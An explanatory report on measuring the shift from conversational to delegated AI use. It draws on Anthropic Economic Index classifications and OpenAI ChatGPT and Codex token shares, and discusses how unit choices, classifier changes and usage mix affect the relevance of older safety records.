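# The shift in AI use from conversation to delegated work, and what it means for older safety evidence

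## What is being counted, and why it matters for safety records

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, first became widely used for conversation. People now also give them work to complete and collect the results. A blog post can be written either way. In a chat app, the writer asks for an outline, objects to the second point, asks for an opening, corrects a fact in it, and asks for a shorter version before pasting the text into the blog. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, counted the rounds of back-and-forth in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its models. The median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds, though this figure combines the chat app with Cowork, a product in which Claude can also work alone for hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session that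 produces a blog post has one human prompt.

Writing the post over 13 rounds is *conversational use*, in which a person and a model exchange messages, and the person makes the decisions and acts on each reply. Handing it over in one prompt is *delegated use*, in which a person or a program gives the model a whole task and takes back a result, with little input in between. In delegated use, the model usually runs as an *agent*, using tools over many steps to do things such as run commands or edit files. A *surface* is the product through which someone reaches a model, such as a chat app, a coding agent or the *API*, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. An *output token* is a unit of text that a model generates, often a word or part of one, and token counts roughly measure how much work a model does. The *usage mix* is the split of all use between conversation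 and delegation, measured in a stated unit.

Anthropic writes that only a year before that Index report, most use of Claude was conversational. Much of the evidence on how models go wrong in ordinary use therefore probably comes from chat, and it is unclear how far that evidence applies to a model that edits files for an hour while its user is away.

### Delegation comes in degrees

The word "agent" does not clearly distinguish one kind of product from another. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) found that people apply it to everything from systems that answer one prompt with one response to customer-support systems that work through many steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition and defines an agent broadly as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Under that definition,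 a chat app that runs a few lines of code to check a sum would count.

Products overlap as well. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's chat app, ChatGPT, with Codex, its agent for coding and other work. It classes ChatGPT as conversational and Codex as agentic, but notes that the line is not absolute, because ChatGPT can browse the web and execute code, while some people open Codex just to ask a question. Counting tool calls does not reliably separate conversational from agentic use either, since a chat app may call a search tool to answer a simple question, and an agent may finish a sizeable piece of work with very few calls.

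Several researchers have replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the user still does, from operating the system to observing it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, includes one that runs from AI as a tool, where a human controls the task and automates only the dull parts, to fully autonomous AI. According to the survey, most systems that people call agents are not fully autonomous. The survey also distinguishes autonomy from capability. A model that can work unaided for hours may still rank low on the scale because its user has chosen to approve every command. Anthropic similarly treats autonomy as a property of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user's supervision habits and the product's design.

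An AI can also delegate work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, person or AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a second agent with specialist knowledge. The second agent's logs show a request from a machine, even though the exchange began with one person's question in a chat window.

Any split into two kinds of use therefore divides a continuum, and publishers divide it in different places. Johnston and colleagues classify use by product, while the Economic Index classifies each conversation as *automation* or *augmentation*. Automation includes *directive* conversations, in which the user hands over a complete task with minimal interaction ("translate this document"), and feedback loops, in which the user sends the result back for changes. Augmentation includes task iteration, validation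 and learning. The two methods can classify the same session differently. The Index counts a translation in a chat window as automation even though no tool is involved, while the product-based method counts a Codex session as agentic even if the programmer argues over every line.

### The units of use

After deciding what counts as delegated, a publisher still has to choose what to count. The simplest unit is the user, but counting users gives the same weight to someone who tried an agent once in a month and someone who ran it every day. Conversations and messages vary enormously in size, since a single turn with a coding agent (one prompt and everything the agent does before it stops) can last a few seconds or most of an hour. On the API, there may be no conversation to count. Anthropic can't reliably group the separate requests from a customer's software into sessions, so in its study of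 autonomy it sampled individual tool calls instead. It acknowledges that a job that takes two hundred small file edits weighs far more in such a sample than a job that takes three.

Tokens come closer to measuring the amount of work, but sources count them differently. Johnston and colleagues count only the tokens that models generate. For its cost figures, the Economic Index counts both the text a model reads and the text it writes, including its internal reasoning. Counting the text a model reads gives extra weight to jobs with long documents or large code bases. Work can also be measured in hours. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compares the hours that agents work at the company with the hours that its employees work. One person can run several agents at once, and Johnston and colleagues add the overlapping hours together, so a user's total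 for one day can exceed 24 hours.

The task would be the most natural unit, but it is also the hardest to define. Zhao (2026) illustrates the difficulty in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* with a customer-support model that has to resolve a billing dispute. The dispute may run over several turns, and somebody has to decide where it begins and ends, and how to count customers who give up halfway or ask for a human. Zhao generally advises matching the unit to the service under assessment, since a rate per task and a rate per hour are not interchangeable.

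An invented example of 100 people over one week shows how much the choice of what to count matters. Ninety-five people only chat. Each has 10 conversations of 5 prompts, and each reply takes 10 seconds and contains 400 output tokens. The other five only delegate. Each starts 10 agent sessions and types 2 prompts per session, and each session produces half an hour of work and 57,000 output tokens.

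| Unit | Conversational | Delegated | Delegated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Conversations or sessions | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Prompts | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |
| Output tokens | 1.9 million | 2.85 million | 60% |
| Hours of model work | about 13 | 25 | about 65% |

Every row describes the same week, and even "share of tokens" is ambiguous. The delegated share is 60% if all the tokens are pooled. This is the *token-weighted* figure, which heavy users dominate. The *user-weighted* figure, which averages each person's own share over the 100 people, is only 5% because 95 of them have a share of zero. If one of the other five doubles her output the following week, the token-weighted share rises to 64% and the user-weighted share stays at 5%.

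Most of the published figures come from companies that sell the products they measure, and those companies choose the unit. A pooled token share makes a new agent product look more widely used than it is when a few customers use it heavily. Johnston and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, report the share of users alongside the share of tokens so readers can see the gap, but a headline usually has room for only one of the two.

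### A safety record is an average over uses

A *safety record* is the set of failures that people have observed in deployment, together with the *exposure*, meaning the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred and been noticed. For example, "one harmful outcome in 10,000 conversations" is a safety record, and it describes the model under a particular pattern of use.

Software engineers use the term *operational profile* for the demands users place on a system, the conditions under which they do so, and how often. Two people can run the same program, and one may keep hitting a fault that the other rarely triggers. Zhao, who applies the idea to language models, cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults in those products each surfaced, on average, only once in about 5,000 years of running. Fixing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02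 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that surfaces every five years prevents 0.2. But these intervals hold only for the way people were using the software at the time. If they start using it differently, a fault that surfaced every 5,000 years can begin to surface every five, even if the code hasn't changed.

Zhao writes about reliability, which he distinguishes from safety. A system can fail often without causing harm, so a claim about reliability needs further analysis of hazards and threats before it supports a claim about safety. The overall failure rate is the average of the rates for each kind of use, weighted by each kind's share of the total. The same averaging applies to harmful outcomes, since they also arise more in some uses than in others.

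Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model causes harm in one of every 10,000 chat conversations and one of every 500 agent sessions. When agent sessions make up 5% of the total, the overall rate is about 2 harmful outcomes per 10,000. If their share grows to 60%, the overall rate rises to more than 12 per 10,000, even though neither underlying rate has changed. The old figure would then be too low by a factor of about six. If agent sessions were safer than chats, the old figure would be too high instead. Crude death rates show the same effect. A country with a young population can have fewer deaths per thousand inhabitants than an older country, even if its people face a higher risk of dying at every age.

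The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. In the invented week above, a chat conversation produced 2,000 output tokens and an agent session 57,000. At the two failure rates just given, an agent session is twenty times as likely to cause harm as a conversation. Per token, however, agents are somewhat safer, causing one harm in 28.5 million tokens, compared with one in 20 million for chat. Both calculations are correct, but a user deciding whether to hand over tonight's job needs the rate per session. The rate per token is of little use to her unless she also knows how long the job will run.

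Exposure also includes the chance that someone notices a failure. In conversational use, a person sees every reply before anything happens as a result of it, but in delegated use the person may see only the end product, so a bad action at the fortieth step can go unrecorded if that product looks fine. Zhao separates a failure from the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether a failure took place, and stresses that an oracle can miss things. A record can therefore appear to improve because fewer people are looking. Anthropic also says that the reassuring averages in its own figures on agents can obscure the riskiest and most autonomous deployments.

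### Change between surfaces and within one

The mix can shift *between surfaces*, when people move to another product. If the blogger gives up the chat app for Claude Code, the change shows up in counts of users or tokens per product. The mix can also shift *within a surface*, when people use the same product differently or the product itself changes. The blogger might stop revising paragraph by paragraph in the chat app and paste in a full brief instead, or the company might add tools to the app, as Anthropic did to a chat product that once had no web search or tool calls. Counts of users per product don't show this kind of change, so someone has to classify the conversations to find it.

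The two kinds of change can push published series in opposite directions. Suppose people bring 100 tasks to a chat app one month and delegate 40 of them. The next month they have the same 100 tasks but take 20 of the delegated ones to a coding agent. The delegated share in the chat logs falls from 40% to 25% (20 of 80 tasks), while the coding agent's share of all tasks rises from zero to 20%. People still delegate 40 of the 100 tasks, although the chat figure alone would suggest a fall in delegation and the coding figure alone a rise. In practice, a new product also changes what people ask for. The gap in autonomy between Claude Code and chat comes partly from fuller delegation of the same tasks and partly from a different set of tasks.

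The two kinds of change require different corrections to a safety record. When use moves between surfaces, the chat record still covers chat, though a somewhat different selection of chats, and the agent product needs its own record, which will be short at first. A change within a surface is easier to overlook because the record keeps the product's name while use drifts away from what produced the early figures, and total conversations or users don't show this change.

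How much of an older safety record still applies therefore depends on two things that have to be measured separately. The first is how fast the mix of conversation and delegated work is changing, on which surfaces and in which unit. The second is how much weight evidence from a mostly conversational period should keep as delegated work makes up more of the use. Even a fast shift would do little harm to that evidence if models turned out to fail in much the same way, and about as often, in both kinds of use.

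## Classified conversations with Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic and OpenAI both track changes in the use of their chat apps by having a language model classify conversations. The results show a less dramatic shift than the growth of coding agents might suggest. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat app, the share of conversations in which people hand over a task rose until the summer of 2025, fell back by the autumn and barely changed over the following winter. On ChatGPT, OpenAI singles out asking questions as the growing category.

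### How the Economic Index sorts conversations

For each Economic Index report, Anthropic samples conversations and has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each one. Researchers then work with the totals, without reading individual transcripts. The method goes back to Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), who analysed more than four million Claude.ai conversations for the first report. For one question, Claude matches the conversation to a task, such as modifying software to correct errors, in O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. For another, it classifies how the person and the model work together as one of five types.

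Two of the types, directive conversations and feedback loops, form the automation group. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) defines the three types in the augmentation group. In task iteration, the user and Claude work on something together. In learning, the user asks for information or an explanation. In validation, the user wants feedback on their own work.

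These labels are based on how the user and the AI interact, regardless of the size of the task. A request to translate one sentence and a request to build a website are both directive if the user says little else. The difference between a feedback loop and task iteration is also small, although the first counts as automation and the second as augmentation. A request for three revisions of a letter could be classified as either, depending on how much of the thinking the classifier attributes to the user.

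### The Claude.ai series

Anthropic has published an automation share for Claude.ai several times since early 2025. The table gives the figures on the same basis as its later reports.

| Sample period | Automation | Augmentation | Directive (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| 4–11 August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| 13–20 November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |
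| 5–12 February 2026 | 44% | 53% | about 32% |

The first row differs slightly from the first report, in which Handa and colleagues put automation at 43% and augmentation at 57%. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), the report on the November sample, gives 41% and 56% for the same period. The newer figures add up to 97%, so about 3% of conversations apparently fit neither group. Excluding those would bring the shares to roughly 42% and 58%, close to the original figures, so the restatement probably reflects a change in the denominator rather than a change in how people used Claude. Augmentation was also ahead in a sample from February and March 2025, which the table omits.

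The February 2026 percentages for the two groups come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a third-party summary of the report on that sample. The directive figure in the last row, around 32%, is what remains of its group's total after subtracting feedback loops, which made up about 12% of conversations in the sample.

Appel and colleagues highlighted the rise in the directive share from 27% in the first sample to 39% in August 2025, eight months later. August was the first sample in which automation exceeded augmentation. They suggested that models had become good enough to produce what people wanted at the first attempt, or that people had learned to trust them with whole tasks, and these explanations could both be true. The share of tasks that involved creating new code also rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share that involved debugging fell from 16.1%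 to 13.3%. This fits the rise in directive use, since people would have had less reason to keep asking Claude for corrections if its code needed fewer repairs.

Three months later, the directive share had dropped by seven points. Anthropic concluded that the trend towards automation was continuing, but more slowly than the August spike had implied. It suggested that new product features, including file creation and persistent memory, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. That is possible, but the explanation came after the fact, and the same features could equally well explain a rise. For instance, if people don't have to repeat their preferences because Claude remembers them, they might just as easily hand over a task in one message.

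### How much of the August peak came from the classifier

Between the spring and August samples, Anthropic changed the classifying model from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4. Because this complicates the comparison, Appel and colleagues also ran the older model on the August conversations. The automation share for those conversations was 49% with Sonnet 4 and 45% with Sonnet 3.7.

That check supports the claim that delegation had risen, since the directive share still rose significantly under the older model. It gives much weaker support to the headline claim that automation had overtaken augmentation. If 3% or 4% of the August conversations fitted neither group, an automation share of 45% leaves about 51% or 52% for augmentation, so augmentation would still have been ahead. Whether automation overtook augmentation in August therefore seems to depend on which version of Claude classified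 the transcripts.

The automation share then fell by four points between August and November, but the classifier probably changed again, because Anthropic's release notes for its public dataset list the November data with Sonnet 4.5. The earlier change of classifier had moved the share by the same amount on identical conversations. People may have gone back to working more collaboratively, but the size of the drop alone doesn't show that they did.

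Anthropic describes the shift back towards augmentation as occurring across many kinds of occupations, and Appel and colleagues had found the same of the earlier shift away from it. A change in subject matter, such as less programming and more fiction writing, is therefore unlikely to explain either shift. A change in the classifier could still explain them, because a model more inclined to label exchanges as directive would do so in legal work and poetry alike.

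Sampling noise has almost no effect on these numbers. Anthropic took a million Claude.ai conversations for the August sample and another million for February. In a simple random sample of that size, a share of 45% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. The true margin is somewhat wider because one person can contribute several similar conversations, but sampling noise would still not produce a four-point swing, so the errors that matter are those that a larger sample would not reduce.

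A small calculation shows how such errors behave. Suppose that a classifier recognises 90% of automated conversations, and that it wrongly labels 10% of all the others as automated. If the true automation share is 40%, the measured share is

0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42%.

An imperfect classifier that never changes will make a trend look flatter than it is. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of automated conversations and wrongly labels 10% of the others as automated. If the true share of automated conversations rises from 40% to 50%, the measured share rises only from 42% to 50%, so a ten-point change looks like eight. Replacing the classifier can make a steady share appear to rise. If the new classifier still correctly labels 90% of automated conversations but wrongly labels 15% of the others, and the true share stays at 40%, the measured share goes from 42% to 45%.

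Measured with the older classifier, automation on Claude.ai rose from 41% in the first sample to 45% in August 2025, if the first report's classifier behaved much like Sonnet 3.7. In the next two samples it was 45% and 44%. The most cautious reading is that automation rose modestly in the first half of 2025 and changed very little in the next six months.

### Newcomers, holidays and the make-up of the sample

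A category's share of conversations can also change because the mix of users changes. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the report on the February sample, describes an influx of casual users. The sampling week overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. Between November and February, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Holidays explain some of the fall in coursework, which was 12 points in countries where most students were on winter break and 5 points where term was under way.

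In the February data, newer users were more directive than longer-standing ones, which suggests that casual users raise the delegated share. Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, and Business Data Solutions gives the breakdown.

| Interaction type | Signed up less than six months ago | Signed up six months ago or more |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 38.1% | 29.4% |
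| Feedback loop | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Task iteration | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Validation | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Learning | 21.3% | 24.7% |

This conflicts with Anthropic's earlier hypothesis, raised by Appel and colleagues in 2025, that people delegate more as they gain experience. Anthropic acknowledges the conflict. Established users were also more likely to have a successful conversation, by 3 to 5 percentage points depending on which other factors were held constant, although Claude judged whether conversations succeeded. These results don't prove that individuals become less directive over time. Early adopters may always have worked differently, and the data don't include people who signed up a year ago and then stopped using Claude.

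New users often delegate small tasks. The requests most associated with them include writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party, while those most associated with established users include AI research and revising manuscripts. An influx of new users can therefore raise the directive share even as the typical conversation contains less work. Anthropic found that conversations in February involved slightly simpler tasks than in November, and that users gave Claude slightly more autonomy. The automation share doesn't reflect this dilution because it doesn't measure how much work each delegated conversation involves.

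The directive share differs by 8.7 points between new and established users, so a 10-point increase in new users' share of the sample would raise it by less than one point. For a change in tenure to explain the drop from 39% to 32% in the autumn of 2025, about 80 of every 100 conversations would have had to shift from new users to established ones within three months, which is not credible for a product that was gaining users.

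Other changes in who uses Claude could raise or lower the automation share. Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with low use per head were more likely to delegate complete tasks, even after controlling for the kinds of task they brought. Growth in those countries would therefore raise the automation share even if no one changed how they used Claude. In a 2026 survey linked to usage data, Anthropic found that the automated share of use was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women, so a user base closer to the general population could well have a lower automation share.

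A safety record also depends on the mix of conversations sampled. The automation share on Claude.ai was almost the same in November and February, but the share of personal conversations rose by seven percentage points. A record of failures from November would therefore give less weight to bad personal advice, for example, than one from February.

### Coding leaves the chat app for the API

The API series is shorter. In August 2025, Appel and colleagues found that 77% of API use followed automation patterns, compared with about half on Claude.ai. They attributed the difference to the nature of the API, where often nobody is there to reply. The figure covers only traffic sent directly to Anthropic, so it excludes use through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud Vertex, two cloud platforms that resell access to Claude. For November 2025, Anthropic still described API traffic as dominated by automation.

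Over the same period, coding was moving out of the chat app. Computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. On the API, they rose from 44% in August to 46% in November. The February figure for Claude.ai, 35%, isn't directly comparable with November's because Anthropic had switched to a newer edition of the occupational codes. Anthropic reports that, in relative terms, the share has fallen 18% on Claude.ai and risen 14% on the API since August.

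It describes the move from augmentative use in the chat app to more automated workflows on the API. A programmer who used to paste code into a chat window and discuss it may now give the whole job to Claude Code. The chat data then loses an augmentative conversation, which slightly raises the automation share of the remaining conversations. The much larger change in how that programmer works appears only in the API data.

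Anthropic reports that automation on the API "decreased sharply" in the February sample, although the evidence above would suggest a rise. The main text does not explain the drop, and its size appears only in a chart in the appendix. The drop is even more surprising because two highly automated kinds of work at least doubled their share of API traffic between November and February: sales outreach, including drafting cold emails and researching potential customers, and market operations, in which Claude monitors trading positions and proposes investments.

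Anthropic also writes that augmentation on the API rose only slightly. If automation fell sharply over the same period, most of its lost share must have gone to requests that fit neither group. It seems more likely that a growing number of transcripts did not fit the five categories, which were designed for conversations, than that businesses had started to collaborate more closely with Claude.

Claude Code is a likely cause. Anthropic includes Claude Code traffic in the API sample, and by February it made up a large part of that sample. When a programmer gives Claude Code one job, the software splits it into many smaller requests, and the classifier labels each one as a separate task. An instruction to repair a failing test might lead to one request to find the relevant file, another to explain an error message and a third to check the edited code. On its own, the request about the error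 message resembles learning and the check resembles validation, while the file search may not resemble any particular category. Few of these requests would look like delegation, even though the programmer delegated the whole job.

Anthropic uses this splitting to explain why the API's most common tasks did not take up a much larger share of traffic despite the influx of coding. The published shares allow a rough test of whether it also explains the fall in automation. A relative rise of 14% from 44% brings coding to about 50% of API traffic in February, four points more than in November. If none of the additional coding requests counted as automated, and they displaced traffic that was 77% automated, the overall automation share would fall by about three points, which most people would not call a sharp fall.

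An increase in coding alone therefore wouldn't explain the fall in the automation share. Claude Code would also have to have replaced other kinds of coding traffic within the sample. Suppose the classifier labels 40% of Claude Code's requests and 77% of all others as automated. If Claude Code grows from 10% to 40% of the sample, the automation share drops from about 73% to 62%, even if coding as a whole has hardly grown. Under assumptions like these, the splitting could account for much of the fall, but the published text doesn't establish that it did. Separate figures for Claude Code and the rest of the API would settle the question. Until then, the February result is weak evidence about how much businesses delegate.

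### Comparing the same output across products

Anthropic changed how it collects the data for its June 2026 report. Each earlier report used a sample from a single period of about seven days. Anthropic now samples conversations continuously, which lets it track use by the hour, and publishes monthly totals. The new data show that use varies with the calendar. Personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample includes a weekend, but it can still fall in an unusual week, as the February sample did.

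Anthropic also began recording what each conversation produced, using more than 30 categories such as documents, explanations and apps. The main text of the June report gives no new overall split into automation and augmentation to extend the earlier series, but the report does allow a comparison between people who want the same thing from different products.

Autonomy is Claude's rating, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"), of how much the model gets to decide for itself. It differs from automation. A translation request may be fully directive but score low on autonomy because the original text determines most of the answer. A request for a website scores high because the user leaves the layout, the wording and much else to Claude.

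On average, Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations, and they score higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output that Anthropic compared. The gap is 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets. About two thirds of the average gap, or roughly 0.25 points, arises because people delegate more of the decisions in Claude Code when they make the same kind of thing. The remaining third, about 0.12 points, arises because people use Claude Code more for the kinds of output where they leave many of the decisions to the model whichever product they use. The blog posts that take a median of 13 rounds in chat and Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code belong to the first part, because the requests are similar.

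Claude Code also tends to run on stronger models. Opus, Anthropic's most capable class at the time of the comparison, serves 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. To check whether the stronger models produced the gap, Anthropic compared conversations that ran on the same model. Among Sonnet conversations, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model.

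That inference needs some care because people chose which product to use. Those who have already decided to hand over a job are more likely to open Claude Code, and those who want to think a problem through are more likely to open the chat app. The gap measures how differently people use the two products, but it doesn't show how much a particular person's habits would change if they switched. It may also understate the difference between agents and plain chat, since Anthropic pools chat with Cowork, where some of the work is agentic.

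Still, the difference between products is large by the standards of the Index. It is more than ten times the rise in average autonomy on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, which was about 0.02 points on what appears to be the same scale. A person who starts taking jobs to Claude Code probably increases overall delegation more than three months of changing habits inside the chat app.

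### Asking and doing on ChatGPT

OpenAI classifies ChatGPT messages by what the user wants. In *asking*, the user wants information or advice. In *doing*, the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task. In *expressing*, the user shares views or feelings and wants neither. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 working paper by its economists and David Deming of Harvard, who analysed 1.5 million conversations on consumer plans. They found that asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%, and that asking was growing faster than doing.

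ChatGPT's users were moving towards questions in roughly the same months that Anthropic recorded a jump in directive conversations. The companies measure different things, which makes the two findings easier to reconcile. OpenAI's "doing" category includes any request for output, however closely the user supervises it. If someone writes a blog post over 13 rounds and asks for a change to the text in each, OpenAI can count 13 "doing" messages. Anthropic would count one conversation and probably label it task iteration, which is a form of augmentation. If someone asks a single factual question and leaves with the answer, OpenAI would call that "asking", while Anthropic's classifier for Claude.ai would have to choose between learning and a directive exchange with very little back-and-forth.

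The share of "doing" messages therefore can't be used as an automation share. It sets a loose upper limit on how many messages could be delegating work, but it doesn't measure how much judgment the user has kept. The user bases also differ. About 70% of consumer ChatGPT use was unrelated to work, whereas work was the largest category on Claude.ai, at 46% of conversations in November 2025. OpenAI interprets the popularity of "asking" messages as a sign that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. This finding is also favorable to its product, but the counts don't depend on that interpretation.

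OpenAI has since begun publishing this kind of analysis regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) tracks the three categories in a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026, with monthly data for download. It covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage for themselves. In an update on the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI reported that the balance between work and other uses on consumer accounts was still following past trends.

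The series leaves out enterprise accounts and all use of the Codex agent, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. The omission can also make delegation appear to fall when it has only moved to Codex. If people moved a quarter of their 2025 "doing" messages from ChatGPT to Codex and nothing else changed, 90 of every 100 original messages would remain in the sample (49 asking, 30 doing and 11 expressing). Asking would rise from 49% to 54% of the total, and doing would fall from 40% to 33%.

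Nobody in that example asks more questions than before. The share of questions on ChatGPT can therefore rise while delegation grows across OpenAI's products as a whole, which is why Johnston and colleagues' token counts, which include Codex, can show a shift toward delegation.

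## Token shares on OpenAI products and OpenRouter

OpenAI has published token counts that cover both ChatGPT and Codex, so they still include work that people move from one to the other. OpenRouter, which passes requests from developers and apps to hundreds of models, has published figures on its traffic. In both cases, agents account for most of the tokens in at least part of the data, but counting the same use differently makes the shift look much smaller.

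### Codex and ChatGPT in three populations

Johnston and colleagues divide OpenAI's users into individuals on personal plans, members of organizations on the Business and Enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own workers. For each group, over a 28-day window, they report the share of people active on either product who used Codex at least once, and Codex's share of the two products' combined output tokens. The figures below are for June 2026.

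| Population | Users who used Codex | Output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI workers | nearly all | 99.8% |

Going by users, chat still dominates everywhere outside OpenAI. Going by tokens, organizations have already moved most of their use to an agent.

The two columns differ because Codex users generate far more tokens per person than ChatGPT users. Among individuals, fewer than 1% of active users produced 16.5% of the tokens on Codex, and at least 99% produced the other 83.5% on ChatGPT. The average Codex user therefore generated at least 19 times as many tokens on Codex as the average ChatGPT user did on ChatGPT. For organizations, the same calculation gives a factor of at least 8. Codex had 5 million weekly users in early June, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers, according to Help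 Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026).

Johnston and colleagues also check their labels for the two products against what the models did. In the week before 11 June, the model called at least one tool in 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns, so about two in five Codex turns involved no tool. If ChatGPT handles more than about 2.8 times as many turns as Codex (60.3 divided by 21.9), most of the turns in which an OpenAI model uses a tool take place in ChatGPT. ChatGPT has so many more users that this is very likely already true. Many of its tool calls are presumably web searches, which can do less damage than commands run on a user's computer, but treating ChatGPT as pure conversation in a safety record would still misdescribe about a fifth of its turns.

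### The average engineer and all engineers together

In the paper's data on engineers at organizations outside OpenAI, the average engineer gets 26.8% of their output tokens from Codex, a share that has quintupled since the start of 2026. Codex generates 88.3% of these engineers' combined output tokens, a figure that gives more weight to engineers who generate more tokens.

A simplified case shows how both can be true. Suppose that 26.8% of engineers use only Codex and the other 73.2% use only ChatGPT. The average engineer's Codex share is then 26.8%. For Codex to produce 88.3% of tokens, each Codex engineer has to generate about 21 times as many tokens as each ChatGPT engineer. In reality, some people use both products, but Johnston and colleagues similarly explain that most people in these firms don't use Codex at all, and that those who do use it heavily.

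The pattern recurs in legal teams, where the average user gets 1.9% of their tokens from Codex, while Codex generates 17.6% of the teams' total tokens. The job figures come only from firms with good records of job titles, and a language model sorted the titles into groups. These firms may not be typical of OpenAI's business customers, but that wouldn't affect the comparison between the two measures, since both cover the same people.

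The 26.8% figure better reflects how a typical engineer in these firms works with AI, while the 88.3% figure better reflects where the models do most of their work. If failures are roughly proportional to that work, most will occur among the minority of engineers who have adopted Codex. These firms' safety records would then depend heavily on how carefully those engineers check results and restrict what the agent can do. Early adopters might be better than their colleagues at spotting an agent's mistakes, or more willing to let it run unchecked, and token shares don't show which.

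### OpenAI's workforce as a preview

Inside OpenAI, the choice of measure matters much less. Codex generates 99.8% of the workforce's tokens, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that it generates more than 85% of the average worker's tokens. Through August 2025, that average was below 10%. Engineers moved first, and by December the average engineer did most of their AI work on Codex. Legal and recruiting staff were still close to zero in January 2026, but reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month.

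OpenAI presents this as a picture of the future of work, but Johnston and colleagues describe the company as an unusually favorable environment whose AI use isn't representative of typical organizations today. Its workers face no limits on how much they use it, know the models well and share tips. The rapid change in legal and recruiting coincided with an internal campaign to adopt Codex that included training sessions.

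The paper mentions OpenAI's campaign to encourage employees to use Codex, although The Next Web's *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (2026) objects that the paper doesn't address whether there was such encouragement. But the paper doesn't try to separate the campaign's effect from that of better tools, and the share in legal and recruiting might have risen much more slowly without the campaign. The OpenAI figures are good evidence that an office can move almost entirely to agents within a year, but much weaker evidence that other offices will.

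The Next Web also points out that every figure in the paper comes from OpenAI, that no outside party has verified them, and that the company was preparing for a possible stock market listing. Two of the paper's academic authors contributed as paid contractors. These are good reasons to be wary of which numbers OpenAI puts in its headlines, but weaker reasons to doubt the numbers themselves, because the paper also reports that fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex in the previous month, which does little to promote the product.

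### Heavy and typical firms

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August 2026 as part of a recurring series on its business customers, reports that Codex accounted for 64% of enterprise customers' combined output tokens in June. This nearly matches the 63.3% for organizations, but it provides little independent confirmation because both figures come from OpenAI's usage data for the same month and largely overlapping customers.

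OpenAI's announcement, *From assistance to execution* (2026), acknowledges that the 64% reflects both how often people use Codex and how much output its tasks produce. Diario TI's *OpenAI detecta una brecha creciente en el uso empresarial de agentes*, a Spanish-language news report, explains that the figure therefore doesn't mean Codex had 64% of the users or of the tasks.

*Enterprise signals* also ranks firms each month by output tokens per active user. It compares the top tenth, which it calls frontier firms, with typical firms between the 45th and 55th percentiles. Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in January and 8.3 times as many in June. The gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times.

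As this gap widens, a pooled share increasingly reflects usage at a few firms. If every firm had the same number of active users, and all firms outside the top tenth used as many tokens per user as the typical firm, the top tenth would have generated about 22% of all tokens in January and about 48% in June. Nearly half of the tokens used to calculate the 64% would then come from a tenth of the firms. The true shares depend on firm sizes and on token use at firms between the typical firm and the top tenth.

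OpenAI interprets the figures as leading firms pulling away from the rest. However, the firms in the top tenth in June may not be the same ones as in January. Ranking firms by tokens also favors those that have adopted agents, because agents produce so many tokens. A firm could enter the top group because a few engineers started running long Codex jobs, even if most of its staff worked as before.

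OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, the first edition of the series, offers a partial check. Frontier firms sent 16 times as many Codex messages per worker as typical firms. The number of messages doesn't grow with the length of an agent's output, so heavy-use firms seem to turn to Codex more often as well as get more output from each request. That edition put the overall gap in tokens per worker at 3.5 times, but it defined frontier firms by the 95th percentile, so the 3.5 and 8.3 figures don't belong in the same data series.

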